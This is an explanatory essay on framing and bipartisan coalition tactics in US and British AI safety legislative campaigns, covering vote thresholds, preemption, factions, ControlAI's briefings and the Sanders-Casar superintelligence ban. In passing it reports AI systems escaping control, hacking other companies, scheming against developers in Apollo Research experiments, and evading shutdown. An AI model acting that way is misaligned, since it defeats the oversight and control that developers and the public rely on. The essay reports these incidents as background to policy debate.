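# Framing and bipartisan coalition tactics in AI safety legislative campaigns

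## What framing means in a legislature, and why both parties are needed

AI safety legislation aims to reduce the harm that advanced AI systems could do. In the United States, the best-known bills apply to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. A typical bill makes these companies publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to a public authority, or leave employees free to report dangers. Supporters include research nonprofits, child-safety groups, unions, religious conservatives and some of the AI companies themselves, and they disagree about what is wrong with AI. Some fear human extinction, while others worry about foreign spies, chatbots that harm teenagers, layoffs, or the power of a few very large companies.

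A campaign therefore has to decide which worry to raise with a legislator, which means choosing a frame. A frame is the way a message presents an issue, and it consists of a harm, someone to blame, a remedy and a messenger. The messenger is easy to overlook because the text does not include them.

A dispute over data centers in New York contains all four elements. In 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on new data centers, and a progressive state senator, Kristen Gonzalez, toured upstate towns to press her to sign a stronger bill. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quotes the head of a local environmental group, who asked the governor not to leave small rural towns at the mercy of an "extractive industry". In this frame, the harm is the drain on small towns, the industry is to blame, the remedy is the governor's signature, and the messenger is local. A White House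 official answered with a different frame, in which the harm was a weaker position against China, Democrats were to blame, and the remedy was the Trump administration's energy agenda.

A good frame can fail because of who delivers it. Humans First, a group chaired by the longtime Tea Party figure Amy Kremer, protests against data centers in the name of an "America First AI policy", which should appeal to Republicans. But Axios also found that conservative outlets disavowed the group and accused it of being a front for the left, and a source familiar with the administration said that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

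### Attention, side and remedy

A frame can change whether a legislator attends to an issue, which side the legislator takes, and which remedy the legislator will accept. Success at one of these is no guarantee of the others, as the events of September 2026 made plain. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Two months earlier, an OpenAI test had led to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Congress paid attention, and its members then went in several directions, which LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, followed:

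- Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, negotiated over a bill of "commonsense guardrails".
- Senator Bernie Sanders prepared a ban on superintelligence and a broader pause in AI development.
- Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions ahead of a subcommittee investigation.
- Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked for a "kill switch", meaning a duty on developers to be able to shut a model down.

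Unlike these legislators, House Speaker Mike Johnson did not want the government to act. The warnings had gotten his attention but had not changed his position. In two television interviews on September 13, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, he opposed halting development, warned about China, and said companies had a responsibility to make their own products safe.

Campaigns most often lose track of their argument when they turn to the remedy, because a legislator can agree completely about a harm and still sponsor a different bill. Suppose a bill requires each frontier developer to hire an independent auditor to test its models for dangerous abilities and check that the company has followed its published safety plan. An advocate could pitch that requirement in five ways.

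| Pitch | Harm named | Who is to blame | A fitting messenger | Does the harm lead to an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A model helps someone make a biological weapon, or escapes human control | Developers racing one another | A former lab researcher | Yes. Outside tests can find the ability before it does damage. A listener who is fully persuaded may prefer a ban. |
| Security | Spies steal a model, or criminals use it to attack a power grid | Hostile states and careless developers | A retired intelligence official | Partly. An auditor can check a company's defenses, but secret testing by a government agency or export controls fit the harm as well. |
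| Children | A chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm | The company that sells it | A parent | Only if the audit covers that harm. The more direct remedies are a legal duty of care, age checks and lawsuits. |
| Jobs | Employers replace workers with AI | Employers and AI companies | A union leader | No. A model can pass every safety test and still replace a clerk. Notice of layoffs, taxes or bargaining rights fit better. |
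| Corporate power | A few companies gain too much control over the economy and government | The companies and their owners | A populist of either party | Partly. It is a reason not to let companies grade themselves, but an audited company is as large as before. Antitrust law answers the harm more directly. |

The children's row depends on how bills define their subject. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that state frontier bills count a risk as catastrophic only above a high threshold. The thresholds range from more than 50 to more than 100 deaths, or above $1 billion in damage. An auditor using that definition would have no reason to look at how a companion chatbot talks to a 14-year-old. If an advocate uses that child's story to win a vote for such a clause, the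 clause won't help the child, and an opponent may well point this out.

Even with the pitch that fits best, mandatory outside evaluation has been hard to pass. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act included it, but it was removed before the bill was signed. California's SB 53 gained a similar requirement in July 2025, but the final text only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois made audits mandatory in SB 315, and a pending Michigan bill, HB 4668, would do the same. California has since taken a different approach. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which a state agency designates independent organizations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors.

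### The votes a bill needs

In Congress the choice of frame matters most at two thresholds, and both require votes from the other party.

Ending debate in the Senate is the more familiar of the two. Senators can hold up a bill by refusing to let debate close, a tactic called the filibuster. To stop them, 16 senators must file a motion, and three-fifths of the whole Senate, normally 60 members, must vote for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, most bills can be filibustered at least twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

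The other threshold is for overriding a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025 and 2026, and the Democratic caucus held 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). Even a united Republican party therefore needed seven Democratic votes to end debate on an ordinary bill. Republicans also had a narrow majority in the House. The 2026 midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. From January 2027 their caucus will have 56 senators, including two who are not members of the party, by the Associated Press count (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Democrats had won 260 House seats by December 4, with two races still open (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the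 Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*).

An AI safety bill that Democrats favor now needs four Republican senators if President Trump is willing to sign it. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. These figures assume that no Democrat defects, which is optimistic because the subject divides Democrats too.

Democrats could lower the Senate threshold by changing the rules, which takes 51 votes. They can lose five of their own votes, and Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) reports that at least four members of the caucus publicly oppose abolishing the filibuster outright. Chuck Schumer, the incoming majority leader, has not taken a position. Stella (2026), in *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*, notes that he won the leadership election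 38 to 12 against a rival who wanted to end the filibuster. Even if the rules changed, Trump could still veto bills until January 2029. A frame that only makes Democrats keener does little to get a bill past a filibuster or a veto, because both depend on Republican votes.

Some goals don't require both parties. A House majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas alone, and in September Democrats were already preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Advocates who want an investigation can therefore get much of what they want without Republican support. Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing one. Forty-one senators can stop an ordinary bill, so a coalition too small to pass a federal AI law may still be large enough to block one.

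### Preemption and the state legislatures

Safety advocates have most wanted to stop federal bills that preempt state law, which means overriding state laws on the same subject. Congress can make a federal rule a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which does not. It can also override state rules and put little in their place. The proposed 2025 moratorium would have done this by stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

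The Trump administration has kept trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state laws.

State laws are worth this effort because Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, while several states have. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was still debating the moratorium. Newsom signed California's SB 53 that September, Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois followed in 2026. CSIS finds that the strictest proposals failed, most notably California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which included a kill switch. Milder bills that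 resembled the companies' existing practices became law, and CSIS argues that Congress could use them as a model.

State laws also affect bargaining in Washington, because a company that faces several different ones has a reason to want a single federal law. By September 2026, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. How much safety advocates can ask for in return depends on the state laws staying in force. The Senate's need for votes from both parties does not apply in Sacramento or Albany. Where one party controls the legislature, a bill's fate may depend on a governor of the same party who is concerned about the state's technology industry, and framing the bill to attract Republicans may not help.

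### The factions

Party labels are a poor guide to who will support which AI legislation. Ahead of the midterms, Axios advised readers not to expect clear-cut Republican and Democratic platforms on AI. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) proposes a divide between populists and defenders of institutions instead, and argues that Trump's AI order broke with his own side's populism by serving economic elites.

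A finer map comes from the Higher Ground Institute. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, divides the field into six:

- **The Tech Right** expects AI to bring abundance. It argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and it wants one federal law to preempt the states. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among its large donors.
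- **AI Safety** holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that frontier developers need binding rules now. It wants both parties to own the issue. Anthropic supplies much of its political money.
- **AI Ethics** concentrates on bias and discrimination. It has influence but does not spend on elections.
- **AI Populists**, on the left, think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors pay for their campaigns.
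- **MAGA Populists** come from Trump's own base. They distrust the large technology companies and have turned against data centers.
- **Pragmatists** work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

The map's author, Kate Gage, is executive director of the institute, which exists to help progressive organizations take up new technology, as Higher Ground Labs' *The Higher Ground Institute* explains. She spent eight years in the Obama administration, according to a biography on an *our team* page. This background may explain why the map is more detailed on the left than on the right. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds three camps among conservatives alone. One camp, the Skeptics, draws on the religious and populist right and is close to Gage's MAGA Populists. Its members worry about displaced workers and an economy remade around Big Tech. Their quarrel with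 the Tech Right was public by late 2025, when Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quoted a fellow of the conservative Institute for Family Studies who blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on an adviser from Big Tech.

The most useful part of the guide for anyone drafting a message may be a short glossary in an earlier edition, where Gage's *The AI Factions* lists words that the factions share but understand differently. "Safety" means extinction risk to AI Safety, bias to AI Ethics and the protection of children to MAGA conservatives, while the Tech Right hears an excuse for regulation that favors incumbents. "Accountability" means model evaluations to AI Safety, but antitrust cases and subpoenas to AI Populists. Both groups could sign a letter demanding accountability, but only AI Safety would be asking for the audit clause. Child-safety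 groups have the same problem among themselves. Fairplay and Encode want age checks, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, regards as an identity checkpoint on the internet.

The dominant frame in the debate has changed about as often as the politics around it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that autumn governments met in Britain for an AI Safety Summit. By 2025 "safety" was going out of official use. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan used the word "security" 55 times. In 2026 the arguments were mixed. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands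 of software flaws without human help. The White House briefly considered reviewing such models before release, but its June order made the process voluntary. Coxon's resignation revived discussion of extinction in Congress in September, when voters in both parties were already angry about data centers. In the week that Sanders planned a closed briefing for colleagues on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, House leaders had scheduled a floor vote on who pays for the industry's electrical equipment.

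## Arguing from extinction and catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI system causes mass death or very large damage, for example through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Extinction risk is the most extreme case, in which humanity dies out. Advocates who argue from these risks mostly want rules on how companies develop their most powerful models. Some want a ban on superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at most kinds of mental work.

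Campaigns that argue from extinction still tend to begin with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. The statement proposed no policy, which probably made it easier for the heads of rival companies to sign, but meant that every later campaign had to propose its own.

### How advocates make the case

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) gives the fullest account of the pitch. García Martínez heads parliamentary work in Britain at ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, and compares two ways to open a meeting. An advocate who says that AI poses an extinction risk will be asked "How so?" and must then defend an outlandish claim without an expert's credibility. García Martínez says it works better to hand over the 2023 statement with its list of signers, because the legislator sees the names of Nobel laureates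 and AI company chiefs and starts to wonder what worries them.

Some legislators object that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. ControlAI responds by pointing to people who had less to gain, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and employees who were willing to give up valuable shares.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 1 percent a year, far more than any regulator would accept for a dam. But the figure is one person's judgment, with no record of past cases to check it against, and a skeptical legislator can't commission a better estimate.

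Demonstrations can give legislators concrete examples of AI risk. García Martínez recommends a video of under two minutes in which Apollo Research, a testing organization, explains experiments where AI models schemed against their developers' intentions. In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee co-hosted a closed briefing where members could try out models whose safeguards had been disabled. Such a session is a good argument for stronger safeguards against criminals and terrorists, but it has less to do with extinction because the danger shown comes from the user.

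Real incidents need less explaining, although most have been small. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (July 29, 2026) treated the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face as a preview of worse harm and urged Congress to act before a disaster did irreversible damage. The argument depends on legislators accepting a contained failure as evidence about an uncontained one.

In the last step, ControlAI argues for its remedy by analogy. Engineers must show that a bridge will hold, drug companies must test a medicine in stages, and regulators must certify a plane before it carries passengers. ControlAI asks why AI should be different. A legislator who accepts the comparison has more or less accepted that AI should need approval before release. The comparison does not settle what to do about systems that are dangerous during development, so ControlAI needs the extinction argument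 for those.

### ControlAI's briefings

The group has an unusually detailed record of what happened when it used this pitch, though most of it comes from Britain. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers September 2024 to February 2026, when the team gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 percent of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35 percent. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

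The team asked parliamentarians to support a short public statement, which made three points:

- Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialized AI helps growth, science and public services, but superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security.
- Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

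By May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers briefed had signed the statement, although staff and members who saw the text early on had said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 it had more than 100 supporters from several parties. The first ten were the hardest to get. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and more constituents wrote in. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment, later counted 125 signers after sixteen months of work by about three full-time advisers. It also credits ControlAI with two debates in the Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons.

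The one-in-three rate is a better measure of the briefings' success than dividing 100 supporters by 140 briefings. That would give a much higher rate, but by then the campaign was also attracting supporters the team had never contacted. Even the one-in-three rate covers only legislators who had agreed to a meeting, including members of the Lords, who are unelected.

Signing also committed parliamentarians to less than it seems. The statement reports that experts have warned of extinction, so a signer does not have to predict it. It asks for regulation that the government had already promised, and ControlAI began arguing for prohibition only as parliamentarians learned about the subject. The binding regulation has not followed, but the campaign did refute a confident prediction by people who knew Parliament well.

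ControlAI asks for more in the United States than in Britain. Since mid-2025 it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff on the need for a global prohibition, and helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. It could open those meetings by mentioning that dozens of British lawmakers had already signed, an advantage it had lacked in London. The American totals combine members with staff and count contacts rather than commitments, so they don't show whether the British success rate would hold in Congress.

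### The Center for AI Policy's bill in waiting

The Center for AI Policy's strategy for lobbying Congress was to draft legislation on catastrophic risk, discuss it with as many offices as possible, and have it ready when a crisis made Congress want to act. Its advocates also asked for immediate passage but did not much expect it. The group reasoned that legislators in a hurry would turn to an existing text that their staff already understood.

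The policies it favored would essentially require a developer to check with at least one other party before deploying a billion-dollar model, which is far less restrictive than a ban. That party might be an insurer, an auditor, a government regulator, or an internal safety researcher with legal protection. The case for this is that a chief executive who releases a model early collects much of the profit and glory, while the public bears most of the damage if the model proves dangerous.

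The center's advocates found more ignorance than opposition. García Martínez quotes one who recalls that in December 2024 at least five offices, some on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. In April 2025 the director of a district office asked for material to explain what a data center is. Advocates who want more funding have a reason to tell such stories, but these are specific enough to be believable. If they are typical, many offices had never heard the extinction argument, let alone rejected it.

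The center reported in 2025 that Republican staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk either, but were waiting for the Trump administration to take a position. The center insisted on sponsors from both parties and criticized advocates who had instead pursued an executive order from President Biden. It thought the order reduced the danger only slightly and gave Republicans a reason to oppose the whole subject. Others in the field thought the order had done some good by making safety tests more visible, and doubted that the Republican reaction would last.

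### The argument over candor

An advocate who fears extinction could still talk to legislators about other concerns, but one practical reason not to is that those concerns may lead to a law that doesn't address the danger. If a model can do its damage inside the company that is building it, a law that applies only when the product goes on sale comes too late.

One example comes from the summer of 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Senator Sanders's office, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. The company took nearly two weeks to notice. No customer was involved, whereas arguments about children or jobs mostly concern products in use and lead to rules about those products.

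This frame, then, is almost the only one that leads to limits on development before release. Fear of theft or terrorism can also justify testing a model before release, as in the security pitch, and a halt to data center construction could slow development as a side effect. Sanders has also promoted such a halt, and voters support it for local reasons. ControlAI refuses to back it because it does not address extinction risk. The group wants to prevent anyone, including foreign governments, from building superintelligence, and a construction ban in one country cannot do that.

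Candor also makes a coalition easier to hold together. García Martínez advises against changing the message for different parties, since legislators compare notes and stop trusting an advocate they catch doing it. In the British meetings, a member's party mattered less than personal factors such as a computing background or a child who worked in technology. Tailored messages also leave a bill more vulnerable to amendment, because a senator who supports it for the sake of children has no reason to object when someone strips out everything else.

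The usual objections are that the harm is remote, that the claim sounds extreme and that legislators fear ridicule. The first has the most evidence behind it. One British staffer told ControlAI that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what a single legislator could do about any of this, and García Martínez now raises practical next steps earlier in the conversation. Experiments have also found that warnings of extinction do little to move members of the public to act. The incidents of 2026 made loss of control seem less distant, but a breach at a software company is still far from human extinction.

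The claim sounds extreme, and the usual evidence for it is hard to examine. Axios' journalists called the insiders' warnings impossible to validate but thought it reckless to ignore them. Quoting experts helps an advocate overcome a legislator's initial skepticism, but the legislator then has to decide whether to trust people who say they fear the technology and continue to build it.

Ridicule looks like a smaller problem than campaigners once assumed. Besides the British signers, some members of Congress have raised the subject. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi telling a House hearing that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it's safe". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Min's website, reports that a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 turned to existential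 concerns. But the article goes on to describe more ordinary worries about chatbots handling government data, pornographic fakes, and military systems that refuse to use lethal force, so the legislators' alarm was not necessarily about extinction.

ControlAI does not always put extinction first either. Its 2025 impact report describes the British signers as lawmakers who recognize superintelligence as "a national security threat". Their statement supports that description, which is easier to repeat in Washington than a warning about extinction.

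### Coxon's resignation

The extinction argument returned to Congress in September 2026. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged cases in which their systems escaped control and hacked into other companies. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

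Coxon's case was narrower than the headlines suggested. He said that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, that researchers carried on because they expected competitors to do the same, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the safety work fake.

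Coxon was a strong messenger because he no longer gained from raising Anthropic's value and because senior people who still worked there publicly agreed with him. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Hubinger gave his estimate in reply to Coxon's post, and Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on supervising advanced models, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

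The post had more than 150 million views within days. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained, much as the British parliamentarian had, that it left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

In Congress the warning had a quick but limited effect. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote that it had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and that sources saw the bill from Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune as the only one with a chance before 2027. LaCasse reported that the resignation had largely motivated that bill, but it more likely sped up one that already existed. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft early on September 10, less than two days after Coxon's post.

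The bill also addressed a different fear from Coxon's, which was a race toward systems beyond human control. Cruz described legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Candid warnings got the senators' attention, and they then chose the part of the problem they knew how to legislate on. The Center for AI Policy had been right that Congress would look for bill text in a crisis, but the favored text came from three senators' offices.

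Other members used the occasion to promote their own plans. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties and a new federal agency. In a letter to Speaker Johnson, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues asked for immediate hearings at which AI company chiefs would testify under oath.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

On September 3, before Coxon acted, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The two unveiled the bill itself on September 23.

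The bill would do four main things:

- It would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
- It would ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, to modify themselves or to help design weapons of mass destruction.
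- It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then submit plans before building a system and get approval before deploying it.
- It would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

This is the remedy that the extinction argument calls for. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. According to the same article, the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

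The bill did not win over everyone who shared its premise. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). President Trump, whose signature the bill would need, had told the United Nations that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Because he saw it as a prize, a warning that superintelligence was close could just as well be a reason for him to speed up.

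Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), written from a libertarian position, points out a problem in the bill's text. One of the forbidden traits is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. By their own description, the bill would outlaw systems now in use, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. The sponsors pointed to current models to counter the objection that the danger is remote, but this made a ban on a future technology look like a ban on existing products, which is much harder to win support for.

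Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493. Neither chamber has passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders may have meant it partly for the campaign trail, since he told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that candidates had to start talking about the issue now. In a later Senate speech reported by Giella, in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, he again called for the ban and the pause, and said to those who might call him an alarmist that he would rather be safe than sorry. The article also cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

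In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thought it might attract Republicans. Such a bill would keep the extinction argument and drop the new department and the general pause. Its drafters would have to define what they were banning, because the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

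## Arguing from national security, reliability and American leadership

Advocates who argue from national security ask for many of the same tests and reports as those who argue from extinction risk, but for a different reason. They warn that a hostile state could steal an American model, or that criminals or terrorists could use one to attack the country. A related argument is that the United States will lead the world in AI only if people can rely on American models. Both arguments became more attractive to advocates after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November 2024.

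### Why the vocabulary changed

By the end of 2024, many Republicans associated "AI safety" with President Biden. This association hurt the US AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department office that tested models. That December, Axios (2024) reported that a bill to establish the institute in law had support from both parties and from industry. But Senator Ted Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected because he saw it as an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation.

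The Trump administration kept the office and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the center would do much of the same work as before. The announcement listed "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" as the center's focus and did not mention loss of control.

The Alliance for Secure AI launched in the same week that the Center for AI Policy, which had lobbied openly on catastrophic risk, shut down. The center closed for lack of money, so the timing is not evidence that security language was replacing talk of catastrophic risk.

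Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, also did not make a clean switch from "safety" to "security". In June 2025, when ARI was fighting the moratorium on state AI laws, its spokesman Chris MacKenzie told The Texas Tribune (2025) that states had to be able to respond to new concerns about the workforce or online safety. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and allies including the Alliance for Secure AI wrote to Senate leaders about "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and in the next paragraph about national security and the future of American communities. ARI seems to have matched its arguments to the policy it wanted, using jobs and online safety to defend states' freedom to act and larger dangers to justify binding federal standards for frontier models.

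Advocates still had reason to be careful with the word "safety" around Republicans. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, accounts on X accused people who warned about AI of promoting a left-wing or globalist agenda. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) attributes much of this to industry insiders and political groups, and reports that the accusation persuaded several politicians and even the White House. Two months earlier, Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had announced a $15 million project to win support among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

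### Which policies the argument supports

Advocates who want developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it can argue on safety grounds that the test protects the public from the model. On security grounds, they can argue that it helps the government learn what an enemy could do with the model. They can go further by arguing from reliability that the test is necessary to beat China, because neither an army nor a bank will depend on a system that ignores instructions.

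Judd Rosenblatt made an argument of this kind in the Wall Street Journal in June 2025. He wrote about models that evade shutdown, a standard worry among people who fear extinction, but he called it an unsolved research problem and said the field was open to "whoever moves more quickly". This framing presents loss of control as a contest that America can win. It also makes research funding the natural remedy, and a legislator could vote for that without placing any duty on a company.

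The security argument works best for three policies:

- **Evaluations.** Intelligence agencies and national laboratories know things about weapons and hacking that companies do not, so it makes sense for the government to take part in the tests.
- **Incident reports.** A report that a model has escaped its developer's control can serve as an early warning, much like a report of a cyberattack.
- **Protection against theft.** A rival that steals a model gets the benefit of American research without paying for it. Even a legislator who cares only about winning has a reason to make companies guard their models.

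The national security argument also supports building federal expertise, and a legislator can accept it without believing that AI will kill everyone. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock, an AI law researcher who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", argues that AI may have serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, the government may have to intervene, and only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority to do it. Since expertise takes years to build, he argues that Congress should start now.

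But the same reasoning can hurt safety advocates in the fight over preemption. If national security is a federal responsibility, a company can argue that states should not regulate frontier models. Bullock himself opposed the broad preemption in the House bill under discussion.

Proposals to slow AI development or sign treaties are much harder to defend on these grounds, because a pause gives a rival time to catch up and a treaty requires the United States to cooperate with the country presented as the threat. Alliances are easier to defend. The bill that Bullock examined, an early draft from the two sponsors of the later FRONTIER Act, directed federal agencies to form AI coalitions with friendly governments.

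### Mythos and the White House

Bullock writes that before April 2026 the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state laws. This changed when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find software flaws on its own, because intelligence agencies already understood that kind of danger. Senior officials began to talk about balancing innovation and safety, and even considered requiring approval for models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

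The administration changed course unevenly. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Liccardo (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, complained of "whiplash", noting that officials had suggested banning the release of unsafe models, quickly backed away, and then postponed an executive order on the subject. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's model from its computers and the National Security Agency (NSA) was installing it on classified networks.

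President Trump signed the order in early June. In it, he asked developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bullock adds that he put the NSA in charge of testing the models' offensive cyber abilities. On June 12 the administration went much further, using export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

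The advocates' vocabulary seems unlikely to have caused this. Advocates had talked about security for at least a year while the White House paid little attention, and then it responded to one model's abilities within about two months. Even so, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, remained skeptical in public. The security frame probably had more influence on the form of the response than on the decision to respond. The White House treated AI mainly as a hacking problem and gave the work to an intelligence agency.

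That form had a drawback for the advocates, because intelligence agencies work in secret. In August the White House outlined its review process to a handful of companies but published no details. LaCasse reported that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued.

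The administration's demands kept growing. In October it introduced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By December the force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. Safety advocates had wanted audits and approval for years, but Congress had not put either into law, so a president could drop both without a vote.

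### The Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune draft

The bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiated in September 2026 tested whether the security argument could produce a law. Its Republican backers were unusually useful because Cruz chaired the committee that would consider it and Thune, as majority leader, controlled the Senate's schedule.

The senators did not publish their text, but aides and lobbyists described it to Reuters. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks. Three days later, *US senators weigh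 requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

This was demanding for a bill backed by two Republican leaders. Cruz's own description was more modest. It named only biological and nuclear threats, a shorter list than most of the others that officials and advocates were using.

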